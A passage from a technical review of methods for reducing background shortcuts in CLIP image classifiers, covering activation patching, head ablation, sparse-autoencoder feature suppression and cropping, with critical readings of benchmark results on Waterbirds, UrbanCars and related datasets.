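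An and colleagues tested this on ImageNet pictures they altered in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down or adding fog. Describing the alteration correctly raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average. A wrong description raised it by 0.57 points and a random string of characters by 0.64, so about half of the gain did not depend on a correct description.

Their Waterbirds results are mixed. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%):

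| Scenes named | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.07 | 47.28 | 26.79 | 44.64 |
| Land and water | 16.07 | 66.07 | 16.07 | 44.94 |
| A longer list, including forest | 35.71 | 60.33 | 41.07 | 61.12 |

Eight of the twelve figures are multiples of 1/56 after rounding, and the others match group sizes in the Waterbirds training set, which has 56 waterbirds on land. An and colleagues therefore appear to have used the training pictures. This doesn't give zero-shot CLIP an unfair advantage, but it makes the results noisy. The fall from 26.79% to 16.07% on ViT-B/16 is a difference of six pictures.

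On the larger test set, Peng and colleagues also ran PerceptionCLIP, which raised worst-group accuracy by 4 to 23 points depending on the model. Naming the scene can therefore help even though it isn't an intervention. They also found the method sensitive to wording. In two photographs, of an albatross and a cat in unusual places, detailed scene descriptions corrected CLIP's errors, while wrong descriptions introduced new ones.

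## Finding and disabling the components that carry context

Subtraction and averaging over backgrounds correct a classifier's scores without changing how the network computes them. Researchers can also use mediation analysis to find which parts of the network carry the background's influence to the prediction, and then disable those parts. The parts treated as mediators may be attention heads, single neurons, or features that a second network has learned to extract from the activations.

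### Swapping activations between two pictures

The usual method is activation patching. An activation is the output of one component for one input. Adapted to backgrounds, the procedure in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) has four steps:

1. Take two pictures that differ only in the background.
2. Run the network on both and store the activations.
3. Run it again on one picture, but replace one component's activation with the stored activation from the other picture.
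4. Measure how much the prediction changes.

Suppose someone pastes the same landbird onto land and onto water, then patches one attention head. The table shows the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" in each run, with invented numbers:

| Picture | Source of the head's activation | Lead of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Land | −3 |
| Land | Water | −2 |
| Water | Land | −1 |
| Water | Water | 1 |

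The background is now the cause and the head is the mediator. Changing the background from land to water raises the lead by 4 points, which is the total effect. Putting the head's water activation into the land picture raises the lead by 1 point, the natural indirect effect (NIE). Putting the head's land activation into the water picture lowers the lead by 2 points, the total indirect effect (TIE). The 1-point difference between the TIE and the NIE is the mediated interaction. It arises because the head's output matters more when the rest of the network is also processing water.

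*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the TIE and the NIE from mediation analysis under the names "natural indirect effect" and "pure indirect effect", respectively. Most current studies measure the TIE.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) is an early example of the approach, applied to gender bias in language models. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, Vig's team swapped a single pronoun, such as "she" for "he", and found that the two effects were nearly equal for attention heads. They therefore assumed no interaction.

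That assumption may not hold for backgrounds. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is limited by how much the input change alters the component, how much it alters the rest of the network, and how nonlinear the later layers are. When two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking GPT-2's heads by NIE and by TIE gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in a larger GPT-2 model. A new background changes most of a picture's patches, so researchers should swap activations in both directions.

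Each swap needs its own run of the network. Testing all 144 heads of ViT-B/16 in both directions would take 288 extra runs per pair of pictures, and testing each head at each token would take many more.

### Indirect effects and direct contributions

A head's direct contribution is the term it adds to the final image vector. In the example, changing the background might raise the lead of "waterbird" by 0.6 points through this term. The other 1.4 points of the TIE would come from later layers that use the head's output. The background's indirect effect through a head therefore includes the change in its direct contribution, but can be much larger.

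An early head may contribute almost nothing directly and still matter a lot because later heads depend on it. Methods that rank heads by direct contribution would miss such a head, but they are fast, since one run of CLIP gives the direct contributions of all heads at once.

The distinction also affects what it means to remove a head. Replacing the head's activation during the run changes everything computed afterwards, whereas replacing only its term in the final sum leaves the later layers unchanged, so anything they copied from the head remains in the image vector. The two head-removal methods described next edit the final sum.

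### Removing CLIP's location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues used text to work out what each head does. They compared the outputs of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT had written to describe general properties of images. For each head, their algorithm picks the sentence whose match with the head's output varies most between pictures. It then removes that sentence's direction from the outputs and the remaining sentences, and repeats the search.

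Some heads get a list of sentences with a common theme. The top sentences for one head are "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", while another head's top sentences describe colours. The researchers read these lists, chose the heads that seemed to represent location, and applied mean ablation to those heads' direct contributions.

The results on Waterbirds, published in 2023, were encouraging. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after the ablation:

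| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Both unfamiliar pairings improved on every model. The main cost was on waterbirds over water, where accuracy fell by 1 to 7.5 points.

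A control experiment suggests that the gains are less specific to the location heads than they first appear. Gandelsman and colleagues also ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. Worst-group accuracy rose by 6.7 points on ViT-B/16 and 10 points on ViT-L/14, compared with 11.9 and 25.2 points for the location heads. The best of five trials overstates what random removal typically achieves, so an average over many random sets would have been a better comparison.

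### What removal costs on UrbanCars

Peng and colleagues reran this method with ViT-B/16 on UrbanCars, where the classifier has to distinguish urban from country cars. It did far worse there (accuracy in %):

| Pictures | Plain CLIP | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background and accompanying object both match the car | 82.0 | 58.0 |
| Only the background is misleading | 37.2 | 50.8 |
| Only the accompanying object is misleading | 70.0 | 52.8 |
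| Average of the three | 63.07 | 53.87 |

When the background was misleading, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 50.8%, which Peng and colleagues interpret as greater robustness to backgrounds. But guessing between two classes gives 50%. Each row appears to cover 250 pictures, so the standard error is about 3 points, and neither 50.8% nor 52.8% is clearly better than guessing. The removal may have made CLIP less dependent on the background mainly by leaving it with little basis for any decision.

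They attribute the loss on familiar pairings to "architectural disruption", but their Waterbirds results suggest a narrower explanation. The method raised ViT-B/16's average accuracy on Waterbirds from 77.20% to 83.88%, but accuracy should have fallen there too if removing location heads damaged the model in general. The loss may instead occur because "urban" and "country" describe places. If these words appear in the class descriptions, the heads that represent location also carry much of what distinguishes the two classes.

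Some heads also have several roles. The top sentences describing one head in ViT-L/14 are about dogs, toddlers, a waterfront and exciting sports. Removing this head to suppress the influence of the waterfront could also remove evidence for dogs. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head has a clear role, and suggest that some may have a role only in combination with other heads.

### Why removing a head loses more than subtracting a score

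Mean ablation replaces a head's entire contribution, whichever part of the picture it came from. Subtraction removes an estimate of what the context contributes to that particular picture. Suppose a waterbird appears over water, the head's average contribution is zero, and the estimate of the water's score is exact. The lead of "waterbird" might then change as follows:

| Part of the lead | Original | Head removed | Context-only score subtracted |
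|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, through this head | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Water, through this head | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| All other heads | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Removing the head makes the prediction wrong because it deletes evidence from the bird along with evidence from the water. Subtraction keeps the evidence from the bird and can also keep the interaction between bird and water, whereas removing the head deletes any interaction that the head produces. Subtraction also has a coefficient that users can lower when context is helpful. Researchers usually remove a head entirely, although they could shrink its contribution instead.

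This advantage depends on the background vector containing little evidence from the bird. In the UrbanCars comparison, CounterfactualCLIP improved on plain CLIP for all three kinds of pairing, but it also averages over other backgrounds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of subtraction.

A compromise would be to ablate only the part of a location head's contribution that comes from background patches. CLIP's image vector is a sum over both heads and patches, so those terms are already available. This would preserve evidence from the bird's patches, but it would still depend on separating them from the background correctly.

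### Finding heads from CLIP's mistakes

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Locate-Then-Correct, a method for choosing heads without reading lists of sentences. It uses pictures in which the background points to the wrong class, such as landbirds on water. The method records which heads contribute most to CLIP's decisions on these pictures and compares its errors with its correct answers. Heads that are more prominent in the errors are labelled context heads, and those more prominent in the correct answers are labelled class heads. On ViT-L/14, the method selected only one context head and two class heads.

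It then makes two changes. It replaces the context heads' contributions with their averages, and it strengthens the class heads. For the second change, GPT-4o lists visual differences between the classes, and CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction u. The method updates a class head's output z to

z + u ⟨z, u⟩ / ⟨u, u⟩

which doubles the part of z that lies along u. The choice of differences matters. Yeo and colleagues give "water background" and "land background" as an example of the text features, and doubling that direction could strengthen the shortcut.

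They tested each change separately on Waterbirds (worst-group accuracy in %):

| Version | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Context heads ablated | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Class heads strengthened | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both changes | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both changes, random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

On every model, strengthening the class heads helps more than removing the context heads, and on ViT-L/14 it accounts for nearly all of the gain. The random control is much more convincing here than in the earlier study, because changing randomly chosen heads made every model worse.

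Average accuracy also rose, from 72.1% to 74.6% on ViT-B/16, from 72.3% to 84.1% on ViT-L/14 and from 69.5% to 74.9% on ViT-H/14. But ViT-B/16 got worse at classifying landbirds on land. Its average is only 1.3 points above its accuracy on the worst group, and landbirds on land make up 39% of the test pictures, so its accuracy on them can't be much above 77%. Gandelsman and colleagues measured 96% on this group for an unmodified model of the same size. Yeo and colleagues say their method avoids a trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar pairings, but their evidence for improvement on both comes from the two larger models.

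The method also needs to use only pictures with a misleading background to find the heads. When Yeo and colleagues used all pictures instead, the method mixed up the context heads of ViT-B/16 with its class heads, and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. They note that one head in this model was prominent in both correct and incorrect answers, which makes it difficult to divide the heads into two groups. The standard version needs background labels, but a version that used CLIP to infer them still reached 61.8% on ViT-B/16 and did about as well as the standard version on the larger models.

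#### Effects on other datasets

On CounterAnimal, the collection of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, Yeo and colleagues disabled the same context heads they had found on Waterbirds. Accuracy in unusual surroundings rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Removing the location heads chosen by the earlier text-based method lowered that accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points. This task had 1,000 classes, so losing a head's other functions may have hurt accuracy more than it would in a choice between two kinds of bird.

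These results don't show how the corrections affected accuracy in usual surroundings. Yeo and colleagues report the gap between usual and unusual surroundings for each method, but adding that gap to the accuracy in unusual surroundings gives almost the same figure for every method on a given model. They seem to have calculated each gap using plain CLIP's accuracy in usual surroundings instead of the corrected model's. If so, a correction could have harmed recognition in usual surroundings without changing the reported gap.

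A smaller accuracy gap between groups can also be misleading. Using pictures of people at work, Yeo and colleagues measured the gap between men and women for the ten most biased occupations. On ViT-B/16, the full method reduced it from 74.0 to 10.0 points. Applying both of the method's changes to random heads reduced it to 30.5, which is lower than the 43.9 they got by ablating the gender-related heads alone. The gap may also shrink when a classifier gets worse for everyone, so studies should report overall accuracy alongside it.

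#### Recognising a background and linking it to a class

A head could represent the background without linking it to a bird. To check for this, Yeo and colleagues asked CLIP to identify the background instead of the bird, and found that different heads were important for this task. Ablating these heads harmed background recognition much more than ablating the context heads from the original task did. The original context heads may therefore help link water with waterbirds, while other heads represent the water itself.

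If this is right, a method could weaken the shortcut while leaving CLIP able to recognise a lake. That would be useful when a single model has to identify both the bird and its surroundings. The distinction may not apply to every kind of context, because for gender the same heads served both purposes.

### Suppressing learned features

A head with several roles is a coarse thing to remove. A sparse autoencoder offers smaller units. It is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

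x ≈ Σ_j f_j n_j + b

Here n_j is a direction in the dictionary, f_j measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Ideally, each feature f_j corresponds to one recognisable property, such as water. Setting f_j to zero then removes that property from the activation and leaves the rest unchanged.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of ViT-B/32, with 49,152 features per layer. They classed a feature as a water feature if its average activation was higher for pictures with water backgrounds than for those with land backgrounds by more than a chosen threshold. They set these features to zero in one layer at a time as the model processed each picture, so that the change affected all later layers.

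They chose the thresholds on validation pictures in two ways. The strict version looked for improvements in both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed version put the worst group first and allowed the other groups to lose up to 4%. The best results on the Waterbirds test set were as follows (accuracy in %):

| Version | Layer | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | – | 68.81 | 22.43 |
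| Strict | 2 | 68.99 | 24.61 |
| Relaxed | 5 | 70.07 | 36.60 |

The strict version classified 14 more pictures correctly in a group of about 640. In most other layers it left accuracy unchanged, which suggests that it found no useful features to suppress there. In their main results, Joseph and colleagues list an overall accuracy of 71.95% beside a worst-group accuracy of 24.61%. Their appendix shows that these figures come from different autoencoders, and that the one with 71.95% overall accuracy reached only 21.65% on its worst group.

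The relaxed gain of 14 points is more substantial. Suppressing random features changed the worst group's accuracy by no more than half a point in any layer, so the choice of features mattered. But at 36.6% accuracy, the worst group is still far from reliable. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easiest to separate in early layers, before they mix with other features. The evidence for this is thin, because they picked the best of twelve layers and the best layer differed between the two versions.

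The best measurement of side effects comes from work on a different shortcut, written words. CLIP may label a picture "tiger" if someone has written the word on it. Joseph and colleagues suppressed 495 features related to writing, about 1% of the total in the last layer, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. On one set of pictures with misleading words, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%. Writing may be easier to isolate than scenery because it is usually irrelevant to the correct class.

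*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the weight matrices of each head in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 into 64 directions, 4,096 in total, and describes each direction with a few concepts. The language model GPT-5-mini rates from 1 to 5 how strongly these concepts relate to background or location, and the method disables every direction rated 3 or more. This could preserve the useful parts of a head that the earlier method would remove entirely. But the classifier may still need a direction related to location to tell an urban car from a country car, however precisely the method isolates that direction.

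### Where patching finds information in vision models

Disabling a component works only if the unwanted information is concentrated there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used activation patching to follow information through a vision transformer trained to count objects. Copying the extra object's token from a picture of two objects into a picture of one changed the model's answer from one to two, but only in early layers.

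In the middle layers, the important token was instead that of the object both pictures shared. Copying it from the one-object picture into the two-object picture changed the answer from two to one, so by then it evidently carried information about how many objects the whole picture contained. If information about scenery spreads in the same way, removing the water's tokens in a late layer would not remove the water's influence.

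*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied nine models that answer questions about pictures, using 100 examples for each. Patching only the last token, a common practice with text models, left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged. Patching the whole sequence had a much larger effect, almost all of it from image tokens. A researcher who patched only one position could therefore wrongly conclude that a layer didn't matter.

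In CLIP too, components other than attention heads may be worth examining. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces failures in contrastive encoders, the family that includes CLIP, to the pooled image representation and the final projection into the shared space. It also notes that most patching studies concern text-only language models, so their findings need checking on images.

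### When other components take over

Some of the clearest evidence about backup components comes from GPT-2, a language model that can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads used for this task, including several that copy the right name and others that can replace them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how each head affected the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one.

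Patching one of the main copying heads had very different effects in the two directions. Inserting its normal activation into a run on a sentence with unrelated names raised the right name's lead by 2.58 points. Replacing its activation in a normal run lowered the lead by only 0.29 points, because the rest of the network could produce most of the lead without it. Removing heads one at a time would therefore have underestimated this head's importance.

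Other heads became more important only after the researchers disabled the main group. One backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 points when the main copying heads were disabled, and another changed from harming the right answer to helping it. The effect of removing a group can therefore differ greatly from the sum of its members' individual effects. Disabling all 144 of GPT-2's heads lowered the lead by 3.68 points, less than the 4.75 points from disabling the 26 heads alone, because the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name when those 26 were missing.

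How much this matters for CLIP depends on where the method intervenes. If it edits only the final sum, the later heads have already run and can't respond to the change, but they may still contain the same information about the water, which would limit the benefit. If it suppresses features in layer 2, nine later layers could still recover the background from what remains. This might help explain why the strict autoencoder method achieved so little, but testing that would require patching the later layers as well.

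An ablation can also create activations that the network never produces on real pictures, since a head's average output may not match any actual scene. Replacing the head's output with this average in the final sum only adds the same vector for every picture, but if the replacement is made inside the network, later layers have to process it, and their response may be poor evidence of how they handle real scenes. Yeo and colleagues found no difference between replacing heads with averages and with zeros, but they edited only the final sum.

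Patching in an activation from a real picture reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one head's response to land may never occur alongside other heads' responses to water. Researchers can easily make suitable pairs with Waterbirds by pasting the same bird onto land and water backgrounds. They could patch candidate heads separately and in groups, in both directions, and compare the results with the heads' direct contributions. Repeating the test with different birds on the same background would show how much evidence about the bird those heads also carry, which a correction would lose by removing them.

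## Measuring what suppression gains and what it costs

Suppressing context can correct some predictions and spoil others, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a method. A better evaluation runs the classifier with and without suppression on the same images and counts the corrected and spoiled predictions for each pairing of object and context. It also tests images with the object removed. The published results for CounterfactualCLIP allow the comparison with and without suppression, but not the object-removal test.

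### Waterbirds by group

Peng and colleagues report accuracy (%) on every Waterbirds group for four CLIP models and three sources of replacement scenes. The last column shows the average recalculated with equal weight for the four groups. On each background, the test set contains 2,255 landbirds but 642 waterbirds, so landbirds dominate the ordinary average.

| Model and scene source | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Ordinary average | Equal weights |
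|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, plain CLIP | 88.47 | 34.55 | 59.03 | 94.39 | 64.88 | 69.11 |
| Places photographs | 79.16 | 80.67 | 79.91 | 80.37 | 79.96 | 80.03 |
| Other images in batch | 87.32 | 78.98 | 71.81 | 83.49 | 81.93 | 80.40 |
| Written descriptions | 90.64 | 82.93 | 65.73 | 79.91 | 83.69 | 79.80 |
| ViT-B/16, plain CLIP | 95.57 | 63.81 | 50.93 | 85.98 | 77.20 | 74.07 |
| Places photographs | 92.90 | 86.39 | 70.87 | 79.13 | 86.40 | 82.32 |
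| Other images in batch | 88.16 | 82.88 | 82.71 | 87.54 | 85.43 | 85.32 |
| Written descriptions | 95.30 | 94.41 | 67.13 | 73.99 | 89.47 | 82.71 |
| ViT-L/14, plain CLIP | 95.30 | 52.51 | 71.03 | 92.52 | 75.65 | 77.84 |
| Places photographs | 92.82 | 93.13 | 86.76 | 82.09 | 91.08 | 88.70 |
| Other images in batch | 93.84 | 89.00 | 85.67 | 90.81 | 90.71 | 89.83 |
| Written descriptions | 95.61 | 93.97 | 83.02 | 80.84 | 91.94 | 88.36 |
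| ViT-H/14, plain CLIP | 96.27 | 71.65 | 41.28 | 68.85 | 77.55 | 69.51 |
| Places photographs | 93.75 | 93.92 | 73.68 | 63.40 | 88.23 | 81.19 |
| Other images in batch | 92.24 | 92.68 | 74.14 | 67.45 | 87.66 | 81.63 |
| Written descriptions | 97.21 | 91.18 | 68.38 | 70.40 | 88.70 | 81.79 |

With ViT-B/32 and Places photographs, the correction raises the number of correctly classified landbirds on water by 1,040 and waterbirds on land by 134. It lowers the number of correctly classified landbirds on land by 210 and waterbirds on water by 90. The net gain is 874 pictures, or 15 points of overall accuracy, but about one bird on its usual background is lost for every four gained on an unusual one.

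Peng and colleagues' method improves accuracy for both unfamiliar groups in all 12 comparisons, and they describe the gains as large. But accuracy for the familiar groups usually falls, in nine of the 12 comparisons for landbirds on land and in ten for waterbirds on water, even though they write that the method maintains or improves it.

Accuracy rose on both unfamiliar groups, landbirds over water and waterbirds over land, which is good evidence that the method corrects for the background. Adding a constant to one class's score could not produce both gains, because with two classes it can only move predictions towards that class. Such an adjustment may still explain part of the improvement.

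Worst-group accuracy hides some of the losses because the worst group can change. With ViT-H/14 and Places photographs, it rises from 41.28%, for waterbirds on land, to 63.40%, for waterbirds on water. Accuracy on waterbirds on water, a familiar pairing, fell from the 68.85% that plain CLIP scored. A familiar pairing is the worst group in five of the 12 corrected versions.

The choice of average also changes which version scores best. The version using written descriptions has the highest ordinary average on all four models, but the batch version has the highest equally weighted average on three of them. The rankings differ because written descriptions favour landbirds, which make up most of the test set.

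### How many unfamiliar pictures make the correction worthwhile

Half of the birds in the Waterbirds test set appear on an unusual background, which is rarely true in ordinary use. Suppose the correction adds U points on unfamiliar pairings and loses F points on familiar ones. It then breaks even when familiar pairings make up this share of the pictures:

U / (U + F)

For ViT-B/32 with Places photographs, average accuracy over the two unfamiliar groups rises by 33.5 points and over the two familiar groups falls by 11.7. The break-even share is 33.5 / 45.2, or 74%. If more than 74% of a user's pictures show familiar pairings, the correction lowers accuracy. The other versions give these shares, assuming that landbirds and waterbirds are equally common:

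| Model | Places photographs | Other images in batch | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 74% | 83% | 82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82% | 90% | 79% |
| ViT-L/14 | 81% | 94% | 82% |
| ViT-H/14 | 87% | 91% | No loss on familiar pairings |

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. On images with that mix, 11 of the 12 versions would do worse than plain CLIP. Accuracy would fall from 89.2% to 79.8% for ViT-B/32 with Places photographs, and from 92.3% to 92.1% for ViT-L/14 with the batch version. In practice, the batch version could score below 92.1%, because its replacement scenes would come from the same unbalanced pictures.

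A user may still accept lower average accuracy if errors on unusual pairings do more harm. For example, a camera that warns drivers about animals has to recognise a cow on a motorway. The calculation shows how much accuracy on ordinary pairings the user would give up to reduce errors on unusual ones.

### UrbanCars

In UrbanCars, either the background or the object beside the car can mislead the classifier. The table gives accuracy (%) for plain CLIP and for CounterfactualCLIP with written descriptions:

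| Model | Both cues match the car | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.6 → 86.8 | 36.4 → 44.0 | 75.2 → 82.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.0 → 89.6 | 37.2 → 48.0 | 70.0 → 78.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.4 → 88.4 | 32.8 → 36.0 | 73.6 → 73.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 84.0 → 88.8 | 34.4 → 47.2 | 68.4 → 69.2 |

Even with the improvement on misleading backgrounds, ViT-B/16 remains below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Suppression's best result for any model and scene source is exactly 50.0%, for ViT-B/32 with Places photographs. On every model, either PerceptionCLIP, which names the scene in the prompt, or removing location heads does better on this measure. Most of those results are also close to 50%, and removing heads greatly reduces accuracy on familiar pairings.

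The gains on familiar pairings are surprising, because context helps classification there and suppressing it should remove some of that help. Plain CLIP may prefer one of the two classes in general, and the correction may produce these gains by reducing that preference. Each column mixes urban and country cars, so reporting accuracy separately for each class would test this explanation.

The published average also leaves out pictures in which both cues mislead. If the two cues together lowered accuracy by the sum of their separate effects, plain CLIP with ViT-B/16 would score about 25% on these pictures and the corrected version about 36%. Including them would lower plain CLIP's average from 63.1% to 53.6% and the corrected version's from 71.9% to 63.0%. The gain would remain, but the corrected classifier would look much less reliable.

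### COCO-GB and NICO

On COCO-GB, the measure is the difference in accuracy between pictures of women and of men:

| Model | Plain CLIP | Places photographs | Other images in batch | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The clearest improvement is for ViT-B/16 with written descriptions. Accuracy on women rises from 85.6% to 91.8%, while accuracy on men falls only from 91.8% to 91.0%. With 500 pictures per gender, the accuracy gap between genders has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The two larger models therefore had no clear gap before the correction, and their results provide little evidence about its effect.

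A gap can also narrow because a method lowers accuracy for the group that was doing better, so the table should include both groups' accuracies. The gap can include errors that context didn't cause. A classifier that predicted "man" too often in every setting would have a large gap even if it ignored the surroundings. Comparing accuracy on women with skateboards to accuracy on women in kitchens would better isolate the effect of context.

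NICO has many classes and natural photographs, so its gains and losses are spread more widely. The main measure is each class's accuracy in its worst context. Written descriptions raise the average of this measure over the 19 classes from 89.9% to 92.8% on ViT-B/16, but only from 88.5% to 89.4% on ViT-B/32.

On ViT-B/16, no class loses accuracy in its worst context, and accuracy on buses rises from 73.3% to 91.1%. On ViT-B/32, trucks gain 6.8 points, but dogs, horses and rats each lose between 2.4 and 2.9 points. Peng and colleagues state that all three versions consistently beat the other methods on both models. Their own ViT-B/32 results contradict this, because a competing method reaches 85.6% worst-context accuracy on trucks, compared with 77.3% for written descriptions.

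Worst-context accuracy can also stay the same while accuracy falls in other contexts. For ViT-B/16 with Places photographs, accuracy on cars in their worst context stays at 69.4%, but their average accuracy over all contexts falls from 93.5% to 87.9%. The model may now classify some cars as buses or trucks, which a table of predicted against true classes would show.

Some of the worst contexts also contain few pictures. The percentages are consistent with groups of 45 pictures for buses and 36 for cars. If those sizes are right, the 18-point gain for buses amounts to eight pictures, and a 2.8-point gain for cars amounts to one.

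### Weaknesses in the evidence

Because Peng and colleagues reported only their best round, the test results may have influenced their choice of settings. They used one fixed random seed, and if it was the same in every round, something else must have varied between rounds, perhaps the settings. Choosing settings by test results would favour CounterfactualCLIP over plain CLIP, which has no such settings. The paper also reports no error bars.

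A user has to pick one source of scenes before seeing the test results. Taking the best source for each model gives an average gain of 34.2 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but the average over all 12 versions is 29.0. This 5.2-point gap is small compared with the overall gain but larger than some differences between methods. On ViT-B/16, written descriptions reach 67.1%, only slightly above the 66.7% for the more detailed version of PerceptionCLIP. On ViT-H/14, PerceptionCLIP reaches 66.8%, while CounterfactualCLIP with Places photographs reaches 63.4%.

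Plain CLIP with ViT-B/16 has two reported scores for waterbirds on land: 50.93% in the main group results and 59.03% in a comparison with image-distortion methods. The average weighted by group size matches the published 77.20% when calculated with the first score, but is 78.10% with the second. The second score is also identical to the ViT-B/32 result, so it is probably a copying error.

Baselines vary between research teams. Gandelsman and colleagues reported 45.6% accuracy for landbirds on water with an unmodified ViT-B/16, while Peng and colleagues reported 63.8%. The group has more than 2,000 pictures, so chance can't explain the 18-point difference. The teams may have used different class descriptions or trained versions of the model. A gain is therefore meaningful only relative to a baseline that the same team ran with the same class descriptions.

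These problems make small differences unreliable, but they probably don't explain gains of 19 to 48 points on landbirds over water. The losses on familiar pairings are also credible, because a search for the best result would, if anything, tend to hide them.

### Cropping to the object

Cropping the picture around the object before classifying it is a simpler way to reduce the influence of context, but Peng and colleagues don't include it in their comparison. They test four ways of distorting or mixing pictures, and with ViT-B/16 all four have a lower average on Waterbirds than plain CLIP.

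Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping*, add cropping to CLIP in four steps:

1. CLIP ranks the classes for the whole picture, and the method keeps the top five.
2. A detector called OWL-ViT searches for each of the five by name, and the method keeps the box with the highest score.
3. The method widens the box by a fifth of the difference between its width and the picture's. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 60-pixel box becomes 93 pixels wide.
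4. CLIP classifies the crop, choosing among the five classes.

They also tried averaging the scores from 11 crops, ranging from the tight box to the whole picture. As a control, they averaged 11 random crops that each kept at least 90% of the picture's width. The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet pictures with 919 classes, and on the subset in which the object's box covers no more than a fifth of the picture:

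| Model and pictures | Whole picture | Random crops | One guided crop | Guided crops of several widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, all | 63.62 | 64.42 | 63.61 | 64.66 |
| ViT-B/32, small objects | 52.83 | 53.47 | 55.18 | 56.00 |
| ViT-B/16, all | 68.60 | 68.81 | 68.06 | 68.94 |
| ViT-B/16, small objects | 57.75 | 58.05 | 58.65 | 59.81 |
| ViT-L/14, all | 75.15 | 75.30 | 75.00 | 75.71 |
| ViT-L/14, small objects | 64.78 | 64.70 | 66.02 | 66.92 |

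A single guided crop helps with small objects but slightly lowers overall accuracy. Using guided crops of several widths avoids this loss. On ViT-B/32, most of their gain across all pictures comes from averaging, since random crops do nearly as well. On small objects, the guided crops beat random crops by 1.8 to 2.5 points.

Very tight crops reduced accuracy, perhaps because they hid the object's outline. Cropping can also remove useful context. In one photograph, CLIP relied on the distant ground to tell a space shuttle from a missile, and the method turned its correct answer into an error.

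These pictures mostly have ordinary backgrounds, so the results can't be compared directly with CounterfactualCLIP's. A fair comparison would run both methods on Waterbirds with the same CLIP model and class descriptions. It should count the computation needed to run the detector and include the pictures in which the detector finds the wrong thing.

### Removing the background completely

A rectangular crop still leaves some water around the bird. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a stricter test with a classifier trained on Waterbirds. For 1,000 test pictures, it compares the full input with the segmented foreground alone and the remaining background alone, filling the missing area in the foreground version with the picture's average colour. Accuracy (%) was as follows:

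| Input | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 97.6 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 98.2 | 85.8 |
| Foreground only | 88.7 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 85.1 |
| Background only | 90.6 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 97.3 | 63.2 |

Removing the background has much the same effect as CounterfactualCLIP's subtraction. Accuracy rises by seven or eight points on unfamiliar pairings and falls by nine on familiar ones. The average hardly changes when the two groups are weighted equally, but reporting only worst-group accuracy would make this look like a clear improvement.

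The background-only row shows how much of the accuracy on familiar pairings the classifier can achieve from the background alone. But the classifier's own segmentation determines what counts as foreground, so parts of a bird may remain in the background. The masked area may also reveal the bird's shape. Human-drawn outlines and pictures of the original scenes without birds would give more reliable figures.

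Cropping cannot remove misleading cues that are part of the object. *SegDebias* (2025) tests a segmentation method for CLIP on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair. CLIP often relies on gendered facial features for this task, and a crop around the person would keep those features along with the hair.

### Generating training pictures with unusual contexts

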